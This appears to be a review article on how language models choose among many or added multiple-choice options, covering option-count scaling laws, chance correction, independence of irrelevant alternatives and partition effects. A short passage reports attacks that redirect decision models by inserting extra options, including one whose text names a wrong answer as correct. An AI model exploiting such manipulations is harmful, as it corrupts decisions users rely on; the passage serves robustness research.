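On the mathematics problems, GPT-4o seemed to work out an answer before considering the options. GPT-3.5's reasoning was right almost as often with 11 options as with 5, but its final choices were 12 points less accurate. One possible reason is that a slightly wrong calculation can still lead to the right option if that option is the closest number in the list. This was probably rarer with 11 options, because three distractors were within 5% of the right answer, compared with one in the 5-option list.

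### Up to 640 options

In *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options*, Lee and Son (2026) asked models to find the one sentence with a spelling or spacing error in a list of Korean sentences. They used the same 30 faulty sentences at every list length and hid each one among 3 to 99 correct sentences, with 1,000 random draws per length. These distractors came from either an "easy" pool of simpler sentences, judged mainly by length and grammar, or a "full" pool of sentences of every difficulty. The table gives accuracy in percent.

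| Model | Easy, 4 options | Easy, 100 options | Full, 4 options | Full, 100 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 100.0 | 99.0 | 98.8 | 85.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.5 | 98.1 | 97.3 | 71.7 |
| A.X-4.0 | 97.7 | 95.1 | 89.0 | 56.6 |
| EXAONE-4.0-32B | 99.8 | 71.4 | 81.2 | 14.0 |
| HyperCLOVAX-Think | 98.9 | 80.0 | 92.6 | 21.2 |

With four options from the full pool, HyperCLOVAX-Think scored higher than A.X-4.0, another Korean model, but with a hundred it scored 35 points lower. With a hundred options, 71% of HyperCLOVAX-Think's answers and 64% of EXAONE's came from the first 20 positions, although the faulty sentence was equally likely to be in any position. The two Gemini models' errors were spread throughout the list.

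Long lists also make prompts longer, which can itself cause errors. To check for this, Lee and Son added thousands of tokens of irrelevant text to the prompts. This had little effect on the Gemini models and A.X-4.0, but HyperCLOVAX-Think's accuracy on 100 easy options varied by 47 points depending on the added text's content and position. For that model, the effects of list length and prompt content are hard to separate. The 1,000 draws make the averages precise for these 30 sentences, but they are a small sample of Korean spelling.

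*Overwhelmed by Choice* (Lin, Seth and colleagues, 2026) tested models with up to 640 options. On a medical diagnosis task from the hospital database MIMIC, GPT-5.4 scored 98.5% with 5 options, 77.5% with 160, 68.0% with 320 and 49.0% with 640. Three open models scored between about 0% and 9% with 640. The drop in accuracy depended heavily on the task and the model. On HotpotQA, where the model had to choose the relevant passage, Qwen3-30B fell only from 99.3% with 5 options to 91.2% with 160, while Phi-4-mini fell from 88.0% to 28.7%.

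The models were biased toward early options here too. With 160 diagnoses to choose from, the three open models chose 46% to 81% of their answers from the first fifth of the list. Numbering the options in reverse did not remove this bias, so it came from position rather than from a bias toward small numbers. Adding up to 7,520 tokens of irrelevant text lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on diagnoses by at most 8.5 points and barely affected its accuracy on HotpotQA, which suggests that prompt length was a minor cause.

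Lin and colleagues also tracked the gold margin, the score of the right answer minus the score of the strongest distractor. It shrank as the list grew and became negative for two of the three open models on HotpotQA. The right answer's score fell sharply while the strongest distractor's stayed about level, which they interpret as collapsing confidence in the right answer. Part of this pattern would appear even if the model's judgments never changed. Each added option lowers the probability of all the others, but the strongest of 159 distractors is usually stronger than the strongest of four, which can offset the probability it loses to the added options.

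Changing how the model chose an answer helped more than asking it to reason step by step. Lin and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B choose a winner from each of several small groups of options and then compare the winners. They also tried combining its answers across several orderings of the full list. Each method raised accuracy by about 20 points with 160 options, on both diagnoses and HotpotQA. Step-by-step reasoning also helped, but accuracy still fell steeply as the list grew.

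### The option-count law

Khan and colleagues looked for a formula that predicts accuracy on long lists from accuracy on short ones. They tested Laya, the open decision model, on questions such as which of 12 topics a support message is about. For each message, they shuffled the wrong labels once and added them in that order, so that every longer list contained all the shorter ones. With A for accuracy and K for the number of options, the results followed

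$$\ln\frac{A}{1-A} = a - c\,\ln(K-1).$$

The left side is the log-odds of being correct, and K − 1 is the number of distractors. With two options, ln(K − 1) is zero, so a is the log-odds on a two-option question. The slope c describes how fast accuracy falls as options are added.

If every distractor were equally attractive and none affected the others, the odds of being correct would be divided by the number of distractors, and c would be 1. If extra options made no difference, c would be 0. Khan and colleagues found slopes of 0.68 to 0.88 for two versions of Laya on four sets of labels.

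For example, a model that is 90% accurate with two options has odds of 9 to 1. Ten options include nine distractors. With a slope of 1, the odds become 9/9 = 1, or 50% accuracy. With a slope of 0.8, they become 9/9<sup>0.8</sup> = 1.55, or about 61% accuracy.

A slope below 1 makes sense if a few distractors cause most of the errors, because once those are in the list, the others add little. In line with this, the strength of the most confusing distractor predicted Laya's errors better than the number of distractors that beat the right answer in two-option questions. Adding options also changed the odds of choosing the right answer over the same distractor, so the options must affect each other.

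After fitting the formula to lists of up to six options, Khan and colleagues could predict accuracy to within 0.6 points on average for 7 to 12 options, and to within 1.2 points for 16 to 24. A simpler rule, in which every doubling of the list lowers accuracy by the same number of points, was off by 1.6 points on the shorter lists and 6.7 on the longer ones. The slope for support messages also carried over to requests that staff sent to a personnel department. Khan and colleagues measured only the two-option accuracy on this new task, and the average error was 0.3 points for one version of Laya and 0.7 for the other.

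The formula failed on a pool of 35 labels drawn from five different tasks. When Khan and colleagues fitted it to the two shortest lists from this pool, its predictions for lists of more than 12 options were off by 5 points for one version and 11 for the other. Using the slope from the support messages worked better, but the formula still predicted 64% for the fine-tuned version with all 35 options, when the true figure was 54%. All these tests used one family of small models and messages that another model had written and labelled.

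The experiments above provide a rough check on other models. Each slope in this table is based on only two accuracies, one at each end of the range.

| Model and test | Options | Accuracy (%) | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B after ten-option training, MMLU-Pro | 2 to 10 | 77.0 to 58.6 | 0.39 |
| Qwen3-30B, HotpotQA | 5 to 160 | 99.3 to 91.2 | 0.71 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview, Korean errors, full pool | 4 to 100 | 98.8 to 85.7 | 0.75 |
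| GPT-5.4, diagnoses | 5 to 640 | 98.5 to 49.0 | 0.83 |
| HyperCLOVAX-Think, Korean errors, full pool | 4 to 100 | 92.6 to 21.2 | 1.10 |
| Phi-4-mini, diagnoses | 5 to 160 | 85.0 to 9.0 | 1.10 |

The slope clearly varies across models and tasks. Both models with slopes above 1 drifted toward options in early positions, so their accuracy fell faster than equally attractive distractors would explain. The shape of the curve may hold more widely than the slope. For GPT-5.4, a line through the results at 5 and 160 options predicts 66% accuracy at 320 options and 53% at 640, close to the measured 68% and 49%. Some of that agreement may be luck, since the 98.5% at 5 options rests on three errors in 200 questions.

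### When chance correction works

Chance-corrected accuracy is a simpler way to compare lists of different lengths. It treats the model as knowing a share q of the answers and guessing blindly on all the other questions:

$$A = q + \frac{1-q}{K}.$$

Solving for q gives the corrected score. A score of 70% on four options gives q = 0.60, and a score of 60% on ten options gives q = 0.56. The correction narrows the gap between the two scores from ten points to about four.

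If models either knew the answer or guessed blindly, q would stay the same as the list grew. On the full pool of Korean sentences, it fell from 0.90 to 0.20 for HyperCLOVAX-Think and from 0.98 to 0.86 for Gemini 3 Pro Preview. So even after the correction, a four-option score and a hundred-option score don't measure the same thing.

The main problem is partial knowledge, because adding options can change the corrected score even when the model's knowledge of the original options stays the same. Suppose a model can always rule out two of four options but has to guess between the other two. It scores 50%, or 0.33 after correction. If a test-writer adds six distractors that the model can also rule out, it still scores 50%, but its corrected score rises to 0.44. If it can't rule out any of the six, it has to guess among eight options and scores 12.5%, or 0.03 after correction.

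Guo and colleagues describe the chance of picking the right option after faulty reasoning with a formula that includes both kinds of luck:

$$P(\text{right option} \mid \text{faulty reasoning}) = \frac{\lambda}{K} + (1-\lambda)\,s.$$

Here λ is the weight of blind guessing, and s is the chance that the model otherwise picks the right option, for instance because the distractors are obviously wrong. Chance correction is the special case λ = 1. Weak distractors can raise s well above 1/K, while a distractor that matches a common mistake can push it below 1/K. The model then does worse than a blind guesser on the questions it doesn't know, so the correction understates its knowledge.

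### Strong and weak distractors

The Korean test shows how much the quality of distractors can affect accuracy. With the same faulty sentences and 100 options in both conditions, EXAONE found the faulty sentence 71.4% of the time among easy distractors and 14.0% of the time among the full range of distractors.

Guo and colleagues tested how distractor quality affects training by cutting questions down to the right answer and one distractor. To measure a distractor's strength, they had a model answer the full question eight times and counted how many of its wrong answers went to that distractor. They trained each model with its own weakest distractors, random ones or its strongest ones, then tested it on ten-option questions. Qwen2-7B scored 39.9% with the weakest, 46.7% with random ones and 47.0% with the strongest, and Llama-3.1-8B scored 49.4%, 52.4% and 53.2%. The weakest distractors clearly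 hurt accuracy, but the strongest were hardly better than random ones. Models trained with weak distractors soon got most training questions right and wrote shorter reasoning.

Better distractors can have some of the same effect as a longer list. Guo and colleagues measured how often a model reached the right option through faulty reasoning. Going from two options to ten on MMLU-Pro cut the rate from 24.1% to 9.5%, and replacing weak distractors with stronger ones on a medical test cut it from 26.0% to 11.0%. These figures come from a few hundred responses, which a language model judged and people then checked.

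Ordinary scoring treats all wrong answers alike, but a model's choice of distractor can reveal how much it knows. Fei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Every Wrong Answer Counts*, studied the letter probabilities of 189 models on 31,554 questions from 14 benchmarks. They adapted a method from human testing that gives each model an ability θ and each option k two numbers, one for its basic appeal ($c_k$) and one for how that appeal changes with ability ($a_k$):

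$$p_k = \frac{e^{a_k\theta + c_k}}{\sum_j e^{a_j\theta + c_j}}.$$

Weak models might favor one distractor on a question, while stronger models that still get it wrong favor another. Fei and colleagues extended the formula to include preferences for certain letters, differences in overall confidence, and guessing on hard questions.

A distractor is called informative if it is the most likely answer at some level of ability. Many recent benchmarks average more than one informative distractor per question, and newer benchmarks tend to have more than older ones. A long list of options may still contain many distractors that no group of models picks most often.

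On average, knowing which option a model chose gave about twice as much Fisher information about its ability as knowing only whether it was right. Fisher information measures how precisely ability can be estimated from an answer. Fei and colleagues also estimated each model's ability from its wrong answers alone, and the resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.943 with the ranking from all the data. Right-or-wrong scores did slightly better, at 0.979, so the choice of distractor adds little to a ranking based on tens of thousands of questions. Knowing the distractor is more useful in short tests. With the full method, 41 well-chosen questions were enough to rank new models in nearly the same order as the whole set (rank correlation 0.85).

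## Adding one irrelevant or duplicate option

Long lists add many distractors at once, so they can't show what each one does. A simpler test adds a third option to a list of two. Suppose a model has to pick the source of most of a town's electricity. With only two options, it gives solar 0.75 and natural gas 0.25. Adding coal may lower both probabilities, but it is less obvious whether solar should stay three times as probable as natural gas.

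In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed a rule under which it should. Take a short list S inside a longer list T. Under Luce's choice axiom, the probability of choosing option a from T is the probability of choosing anything in S, multiplied by the probability of choosing a when only S is on offer:

$$P(a \mid T) = P(S \mid T)\; P(a \mid S).$$

This amounts to independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), the condition that adding a third option leaves the odds between the first two unchanged. Luce proved that IIA holds exactly when every option has a fixed positive strength v, whatever else is on the list:

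$$P(a \mid S) = \frac{v_a}{\sum_{b \in S} v_b}.$$

Any option can serve as the reference, with a strength of 1. Every other option's strength is its odds against the reference in a two-option question. Under IIA, those odds stay the same in every longer list. Since the probabilities must sum to 1, each option's probability is its strength divided by the total strength of all the options listed.

Teng, Huang and colleagues (2026) show in *Prism-1* that a decision model satisfies IIA and ignores option order only if its probabilities are a softmax of scores that each depend on one option alone. A model that reads the whole list at once is not guaranteed to have either property.

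### Why the odds should stay fixed

The case for IIA comes from ordinary probability. Before seeing any list, someone might give solar 0.30, wind 0.30, natural gas 0.10 and all other sources 0.30. If the list tells them only that the answer is one of the options in S, they should rule out everything else and rescale:

$$P(a \mid \text{answer in } S) = \frac{P(a)}{P(S)}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{P(a \mid \text{answer in } S)}{P(b \mid \text{answer in } S)} = \frac{P(a)}{P(b)}.$$

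With only solar and natural gas on the list, their probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25. Adding wind changes the probabilities to 0.43 for solar, 0.43 for wind and 0.14 for natural gas. Solar is still three times as probable as natural gas, because P(S) cancels out of the ratio.

Teng and colleagues give a version for models that judge each option separately. Let $p_k$ be the probability that option k is correct when judged alone, and treat the judgments as independent. Given that exactly one option is correct,

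$$P(k \mid \text{exactly one correct}) = \frac{p_k/(1-p_k)}{\sum_j p_j/(1-p_j)}.$$

If solar gets a probability of 0.75 on its own and natural gas gets 0.50, their odds of being correct are 3 and 1. Scaling these odds to sum to 1 gives 0.75 and 0.25 again. Adding a third option with a probability of 0.20, or odds of 0.25, lowers the other two to 0.71 and 0.24 but keeps their ratio at three to one.

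Both derivations assume that the list carries no further information, which isn't always true. Test-writers often choose distractors that resemble the right answer. Suppose a history question offers 1850 and 1914, and the writer adds 1915. If writers are three times as likely to add 1915 when the answer is 1914 as when it is 1850, the odds for 1914 should triple, a shift of 1.10 nats. In general,

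$$\text{new odds of } a \text{ against } b = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{writer adds } c \mid a \text{ correct})}{P(\text{writer adds } c \mid b \text{ correct})}.$$

A model can reasonably violate IIA by shifting its odds for this reason. But the reason doesn't apply when a bank sends every customer message to a decision model with the same list of categories, because the list doesn't depend on the message.

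### Red buses and blue buses

IIA also fails when the new option duplicates an existing one. The economist Gérard Debreu raised this objection in 1960, and it later became known as the red bus and blue bus problem. Suppose a commuter is equally likely to take the car or a red bus, and the bus company adds a blue bus that is identical except for its color. Under IIA, the car and the two buses each get a third, so the car's share falls from a half to a third even though the new bus differs only in color. *RLHF and IIA* (2023) gives a similar example with words. If people are split evenly between "dog" and "cat", adding "feline" as an option should not make "dog" less popular.

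Amos Tversky's 1972 theory of elimination by aspects handles duplicate options better. The chooser picks a feature at random, favoring important ones, drops every option that lacks it, and repeats this until one option is left. Two names for the same thing share all their features, so they stay or drop out together and split their joint probability at the end.

Suppose the electricity question adds "fossil gas", another name for natural gas:

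| | Solar | Natural gas | Fossil gas | Log-odds, solar against natural gas | Log-odds, solar against both gases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two options | 0.75 | 0.25 | – | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Luce | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.10 | 0.41 |
| Elimination by aspects | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 1.79 | 1.10 |

The two theories make opposite predictions about adding a second name for natural gas. Under Luce's axiom, the odds between solar and natural gas stay fixed, but solar's odds against the two gas options combined halve. Under elimination by aspects, solar keeps its probability, and its odds against the original natural gas option double. Each change shifts the log-odds by ln 2, or 0.69 nats. For factual questions, elimination by aspects gives the sensible result, because a second name for natural gas is no evidence that the town burns it.

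A test-wise student might go further and reason that if only one option can be correct, two options with the same meaning must both be wrong, so the probability of solar should rise to nearly 1.

### The Jev experiment

Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, ran the largest direct test of IIA on a decision model. They sent 299,463 requests to Jev in October 2026 for about $7. They pre-registered the study, fixing their hypotheses, questions and analysis code before collecting the data.

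The test used 2,500 short texts from three sets: messages to a bank with 77 possible categories, general requests with 150, and news articles with four. In a preliminary run with the full list of categories, the researchers identified two labels for each text: the gold answer, and its rival, the wrong label with the highest average probability. They then asked Jev to choose between just those two, and asked again with one of five kinds of option added:

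- a label from an unrelated subject, such as a news topic for a bank message
- a random label from the same set
- the label most similar to the gold answer
- the label most similar to the rival
- a paraphrase of the rival

The outcome was the log-odds of the gold answer against the rival. Jev rounds its probabilities to the nearest 0.01 and often returns 0, so the researchers added 0.005 to each probability before taking the ratio. They also averaged over both orders of the two answers. They measured shifts only on the 647 texts where both answers had a probability of at least 0.05.

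Because Jev's answers vary from run to run, Rajput and colleagues ran every list twice and computed

$$y = \Delta^2 - \frac{n_3^2 + n_2^2}{2},$$

where Δ is the observed shift, $n_3$ is the difference between the two runs of the three-option list, and $n_2$ is the same difference for the two-option list. On average, noise inflates Δ² by exactly the amount that the second term subtracts. For example, if the observed shift is 0.30 nats and the repeats differ by 0.20 and 0.10, then y = 0.09 − 0.025 = 0.065. The square root of the average y over all texts gives the typical size of the real shift.

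In this table, a positive direction means the odds moved toward the gold answer. The directions are averages for the bank messages and general requests, with the added option listed last. The final two columns cover all 1,000 bank messages.

| Added option | Shift: bank, requests, news (nats) | Average direction (nats) | Probability it took | Top choice changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated label | 0.20, 0.23, 0.17 | +0.05 | 0.1% | 5.6% |
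| Random label | 0.20, 0.21, 0.24 | +0.03 | 0.1% | 5.8% |
| Similar to gold answer | 0.31, 0.26, 0.24 | +0.01 | 1.0% | 5.3% |
| Similar to rival | 0.32, 0.24, 0.25 | +0.10 | 1.3% | 5.4% |
| Paraphrase of rival | 0.52, 0.43, 0.56 | +0.36 | 10.4% | 14.7% |

All five added options shifted the odds in every set. On the bank messages and general requests, the shifts were 0.20 to 0.52 nats, or 1.2 to 3 times the run-to-run noise. Even an unrelated label that received almost no probability moved the odds by about 0.2 nats, whereas rescaling the probabilities would have left the odds unchanged. The odds rose on some texts and fell on others, so the average signed shift is much smaller than the typical shift. Accuracy hardly changed for the same reason, staying between 85.3% and 86.1%.

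The shifts matter more to software that acts on the probabilities themselves. A shift of 0.3 nats turns a probability of 0.70 into 0.63 or 0.76, which could be enough to cross a threshold that someone set using a different list of options.

When the added label was similar to the rival, it drew probability mainly from the rival, which helped the gold answer. This is evidence against the idea that Jev treats distractors as clues. If Jev had learned that distractors tend to resemble the right answer, adding a label like the rival should have made the rival more probable. The gold answer benefited more, by 0.18 nats, when the added label was first in the list.

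### A paraphrase is half a new option

For the paraphrase, Jev's behavior fell between the two theories' predictions. The table compares its average probabilities with those predictions, which follow from its two-option answers.

| | Gold answer | Rival | Paraphrase of rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev, two options | 0.656 | 0.344 | – |
| Luce's prediction | 0.488 | 0.256 | 0.256 |
| Elimination by aspects | 0.656 | 0.172 | 0.172 |
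| Jev, three options | 0.640 | 0.236 | 0.124 |

The gold answer kept nearly all its probability, as elimination by aspects predicts. But the theory also predicts that the rival and its paraphrase will split their combined probability evenly, and the paraphrase got only about a third. The log-odds of the gold answer over the rival rose by 0.37 nats, about halfway between Luce's prediction of 0 and the 0.69 predicted by elimination by aspects. Jev also showed no sign of the test-wise student's reasoning, since that would have raised the gold answer's probability, which instead fell slightly.

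Jev therefore treats a paraphrase as a partial substitute for the original wording. Listing the same category under two names barely lowers the other categories' probabilities, but it splits the duplicated category's probability, so that category may drop below a threshold. On a quarter of the texts, the paraphrase scored higher than the original wording.

### From three options to 255

Rajput and colleagues also extended the two-option lists to as many as 255 options, keeping the gold answer and its rival in the first two positions. When the added options were unrelated labels, the typical shift was 0.26 nats at 4 options, 0.68 at 32 and 1.02 at 255. When they came from the same label set, with unrelated labels used once that set ran out, the typical shift reached 0.80 nats. A shift of 1 nat can lower a probability of 0.70 to 0.46 or raise it to 0.86.

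Adding a single unrelated label shifted the odds slightly toward the gold answer, but adding 253 shifted them against it by 0.31 nats on average and lowered accuracy from 85.3% to 81.4%. Padding from the same set lowered accuracy by only 1.5 points.

Replacing the labels with neutral names like "Option 37" and moving their text into the descriptions didn't reduce the effect, so the names alone don't cause it. Adding up to 128 unrelated yes-or-no questions to the same request changed the gold answer's average probability by less than 0.001, so a longer request is harmless if the extra text belongs to other questions. Jev's scores appear to depend on the other options in the same question, though the researchers tested only its behavior, not its internal workings.

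The study covers one version of Jev and one kind of task, sorting short texts under brief labels. The shifts come from the roughly one quarter of texts where Jev was somewhat unsure. A language model's check of a sample of the added labels suggests that about 15 of the similar labels in the analysis could also have been correct answers, which would slightly exaggerate those shifts.

Teng and colleagues found the same weakness when they added an option from another question to questions with up to 20 options. Jev switched from one original option to another on 3.4% of questions, compared with 1.3% when they repeated the question unchanged. For Mercury Decide, another commercial decision model, the figures were 3.5% and 0.7%. An attacker who could try ten different added options in three positions could redirect 10.9% of Jev's answers and 16.0% of Mercury Decide's. Repeating the unchanged question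 as many times changed 5.1% and 1.5% of answers, respectively, so noise accounts for nearly half of Jev's figure but little of Mercury Decide's.

### One yes-or-no question per option

To stop Jev from comparing options, Rajput and colleagues asked it a separate yes-or-no question about each label and took the label with the highest probability of "yes". This removed the dependence on the list. Added options changed the log ratio between the two yes-probabilities by at most about 0.02 nats, even in lists of 128. But accuracy was 8.7 points lower than when Jev chose from the same lists, and with 128 options the gap was nearly 16 points (69.3% against 84.9%).

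The researchers also ran two smaller open models on the uncertain texts. Kev-4B scores each option separately and then rescales the scores. For Qwen3.5-4B-Base, a general language model, they listed all the options in the prompt and scored the text of each one. The accuracies below are for uncertain texts only, with unrelated labels as padding.

| Model | Shift from one added option (nats) | Gold answer against rival plus paraphrase (nats) | Accuracy, 2 options | Accuracy, 255 options |
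|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kev-4B | 0.01–0.03 | −0.56 | 74.7% | 57.8% |
| Jev | 0.20–0.56 | −0.11 | 72.9% | 62.7% |
| Qwen3.5-4B-Base | 0.70–1.10 | −0.43 | 54.9% | 49.7% |

Kev-4B nearly satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), so it makes the red bus mistake of giving an answer more total probability when it is listed twice. Adding a paraphrase of the rival answer lowers the gold answer's log-odds against the pair by 0.56 nats, close to the 0.69 that Luce's axiom predicts. Kev-4B was slightly more accurate than Jev with two options, but its accuracy fell more as the list grew. When a model scores each option alone, every added distractor increases the chance that one will score too high.

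Teng and colleagues' results suggest that much of the accuracy loss from judging options separately comes from a lack of training. Their method, Prism-1, also judges every option separately. The model reads the text and question once, then reads each option in its own block, which cannot access the other blocks. The option's score is the log-odds of "yes" against "no" at the end of its block. The researchers trained two open models this way on 9,100 questions and trained the same models to answer by letter on the same data. Over five test sets, Qwen3-8B was 78.0% accurate with Prism-1 and 77.9% with letters, while Gemma 4 12B was 79.5% accurate with Prism-1 and 80.4% with letters. Without training, a version of the separate method was 3 to 6 points less accurate than answering by letter.

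The training didn't transfer perfectly to the one test set whose task was missing from the training data, where Prism-1 trailed the letter readout by about four points on both models. Prism-1 is also unsuitable for questions whose answer depends on the other options, such as "Which is the odd one out?"

Prism-1's advantage is clearest when someone tampers with the list of options. Teng and colleagues added an option whose text named a wrong answer as the correct one. With the letter readout, this moved 23% of Gemma's answers and 10% of Qwen's to the named option, even after training. With Prism-1, it moved none. Duplicates remain a problem, because a second copy of an option lowers the probability of every other option by the same proportion. Teng and colleagues recommend merging duplicates before giving the model the list.

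### Laya's widening gap

Khan and colleagues repeated the IIA test on Laya, the model they used for their option-count law. They fixed one randomly chosen distractor as the rival and added the others one at a time. With every doubling of the list, the gap between the raw scores of the gold answer and the rival grew by 0.24 to 0.54 nats in the released model and by 0.80 to 2.07 nats in a version they had trained further. Extra options therefore helped the gold answer against that rival, whereas in Jev a long list of unrelated labels hurt the gold answer.

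The larger figures correspond to smaller changes in what a user sees, because Laya's software divides the raw scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities. For the further-trained version that constant is 5, so a 2.07 increase in the raw gap adds only 0.41 nats to the log-odds.

In the released model, the divisor depends on the number of options. It is 1.91 for two options and 1.00 for six to ten, so a raw gap of 3.6 would appear to the user as 1.9 nats in a two-option question and 3.6 nats in a ten-option one. The released model would therefore violate IIA even if its network scored every option in isolation.

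Khan and colleagues also tested how well Laya's answers to two-option questions predict its answer to a full list. They paired the gold answer with each rival separately and predicted a correct answer whenever the gold answer won every pairing. For lists of 12 or 24 options, the predicted accuracy was within 4.7 points of the actual accuracy. But when they combined the pairwise odds as IIA requires, the resulting probability for the gold answer was off by 9 to 23 points on average. IIA therefore predicts Laya's accuracy fairly well but its confidence poorly.

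### General language models

General language models violate IIA too, at least when they answer without reasoning first. *Measuring the Machine* (Johnson, 2026) describes an early case from work at Google in 2022 with LaMDA and PaLM, which the company has since retired. Johnson adapted questions from the World Values Survey, an international poll, and calculated the probability of each answer. When asked how important family is in your life, with all four answers available, a model might assign 84% to "very important" and 7% to "not very important". With "not at all important" removed, even though it had received very little probability, those figures might become 75% and 15%.

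Under IIA, both percentages should have risen slightly to fill the gap. Instead, the leading answer lost nine points, and its log-odds against "not very important" fell from 2.48 to 1.61. Johnson gives these numbers as an illustration and doesn't report how often shifts of this size occurred.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, measured the effect in twelve more recent models. Each model chose between two investments, then chose again after the researchers added a third with a lower return and a higher risk than either. If D is the change in the log-odds between the first two, their index is

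$$I = \frac{2}{1 + e^{|D|}},$$

which equals 1 when the odds don't move. The average was 0.92 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.50 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.30 for GPT-4o and 0.12 for Gemma 4 31B. For a single comparison, an index of 0.50 means a shift of 1.1 nats and 0.12 means a shift of 2.7. IIA was the weakest overall of the consistency conditions that Buchanan and Foster tested, apart from equal treatment of identical options.

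These scores shouldn't be used to rank the models, because the index penalizes strong preferences. The same difference in expected return moved Gemma's log-odds nearly forty times as much as Llama's, so Gemma's odds could shift far more. The models' preferences also stayed in much the same order, so the added investment mattered mainly when two options were nearly tied.

On questions with right answers, the best evidence comes from small open models. Qwen3.5-4B-Base shifted more than Jev in Rajput and colleagues' test. Teng and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Gemma 4 12B to answer by letter and found that an irrelevant option still moved about 3% of answers from one original option to another. *Measuring the Inconsistency of Large Language Models in Preferential Ranking* (Zhao, Wang and Peng, 2024) asked models including GPT-4o to rank the options of MMLU questions. Removing a wrong option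 often changed how the models ranked the other three, though some of that could be an order effect, since the remaining options also moved up the list.

The details of the Jev results are harder to generalize to other models. Nobody has run the Jev paraphrase test on a large general model, and Qwen3.5-4B-Base did not show the same pattern. The yes-or-no remedy may also lower accuracy. *Large Language Models Badly Generalize across Option Length, Problem Types* (2025) reports that GPT-4o's score on MMLU fell from 84.7% to 59.5% when the questions were converted to yes-or-no form. That probably overstates the loss from scoring options separately, which requires only that the right option get the highest probability of "yes".

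All these tests had general models answer without reasoning first. Reasoning before answering seemed to protect GPT-4o from the effects of longer option lists on mathematics problems. No one has yet tested whether it also protects current reasoning models from an irrelevant option on questions where they are unsure.

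## Splitting and merging categories

Splitting or merging categories changes an option set without adding or removing any possible answer. Suppose a town gets most of its electricity from solar power, coal, oil or natural gas. A question about the source could list all four, or only "solar" and "a fossil fuel". Both lists are partitions: their categories do not overlap and leave nothing out. The facts about the town are the same under either list, so a model that assigns "a fossil fuel" a probability of 0.40 should assign coal, oil and natural gas a total of 0.40. People often break this rule, and psychologists have proposed several explanations that may also apply to language models.

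### How people judge a split category

In *Support Theory* (1994), Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. Each description has a level of support s, the strength of the evidence it brings to mind. The judged probability of A rather than B is

$$P(A, B) = \frac{s(A)}{s(A) + s(B)}.$$

Naming the parts of a category, which Tversky and Koehler call unpacking, can remind people of cases that the general name did not. Suppose solar has a support of 6. If "a fossil fuel" has a support of 4, its probability is 0.40, but if "coal, oil or natural gas" has a support of 6, the probability is 0.50. In their experiments, unpacking an event raised its judged probability, and unpacking the alternative lowered it. People's probabilities for an event and its opposite added up to about 1, but their probabilities for three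 or more parts added up to more than their probability for the whole.

Unpacking can also lower an estimate. Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004), in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, compared questions such as whether a businessman trades with "a European country" or with "England, France, or some other European country". Naming typical members of a category made no difference, but naming unusual ones reduced the judged probability, which support theory in its original form cannot explain. The researchers had predicted these results because they thought people interpret a category through its typical members, so an unusual example would draw attention away from the cases that make the category seem likely.

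Other research examined the number of categories rather than their names. In *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich (2003) asked people about the following week's weather in two ways. Asking whether Sunday will be hotter than every other day suggests two outcomes, so someone with no information might start from a probability of 1/2. Asking which day will be hottest suggests seven outcomes and a starting point of 1/7. People's answers leaned toward the starting point the wording suggested, an effect known as partition dependence.

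The effect persisted when people had some relevant information. In one experiment, participants read part of a recommendation letter that described a job applicant, K.T., as bright and hardworking but somewhat set in her ways. The median probability of an offer was 0.40 when the wording presented two outcomes, an offer or no offer, and 0.23 when it compared K.T. with the rest of the applicants.

To rule out the possibility that the second kind of wording simply makes any event seem less likely, Fox and Rottenstreich asked whether the warmest day of the week would fall between Monday and Friday. Counting days now gives a starting point of 5/7, higher than 1/2. The average answer rose accordingly, from 0.61 to 0.72.

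These were small experiments with students. Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated four of them with 603 Americans. They reproduced most of the results, including those for K.T. and the weekday question, but with weaker effects. They found no consistent support for the earlier finding that the wording changed how many people would bet on a stock.

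In *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, Fox and Robert Clemen (2005) studied a task closer to a multiple-choice question, in which people assigned probabilities to a given set of events. The probabilities were too close to equal. Fox and Clemen suggest that people start with equal probabilities and adjust too little. The bias was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but leading experts in decision analysis also showed it.

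*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* models such judgments as a mixture of the support for an event and an equal share. In a simple version, with $b_k$ for a person's belief in category k and w for the weight on equal shares,

$$P_k = (1-w)\,b_k + \frac{w}{K}.$$

Suppose someone's belief is 0.60 for solar and 0.40 for fossil fuels, and their answer puts a weight w of 0.3 on an even split across the listed options. With two options, solar gets 0.57 and fossil fuels get 0.43. If coal, oil and natural gas are listed separately, solar gets 0.495 and the three fuels total 0.505, so fossil fuels overtake solar only because they take up three of the four options.

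Random error can also make the parts add up to more than the whole. In the model that Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, propose, people estimate a probability by counting cases in memory and misread each case with a small probability d. The average estimate is then

$$\text{average estimate} = P + d - 2dP,$$

which is too high for unlikely events and too low for likely ones. If a person judges a category and its n parts separately, the parts exceed the category by (n − 1)d on average. With d at 0.05, four parts total 0.15 too much, even though the person follows the rules of probability apart from the misreadings. The errors cancel for an event and its opposite, which explains why those two estimates add up to 1.

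### Two coherence checks

Coherence is agreement among a model's probabilities for related events. A tester can check it without knowing the right answers, by asking the same model about a category and its parts in separate questions. The sum check requires a category's probability to equal the total for its parts:

$$P(\text{category}) = \sum_{\text{parts}} P(\text{part}).$$

The product check requires a part's probability to equal the category's probability times the part's share within it:

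$$P(\text{part}) = P(\text{category}) \times P(\text{part} \mid \text{category}).$$

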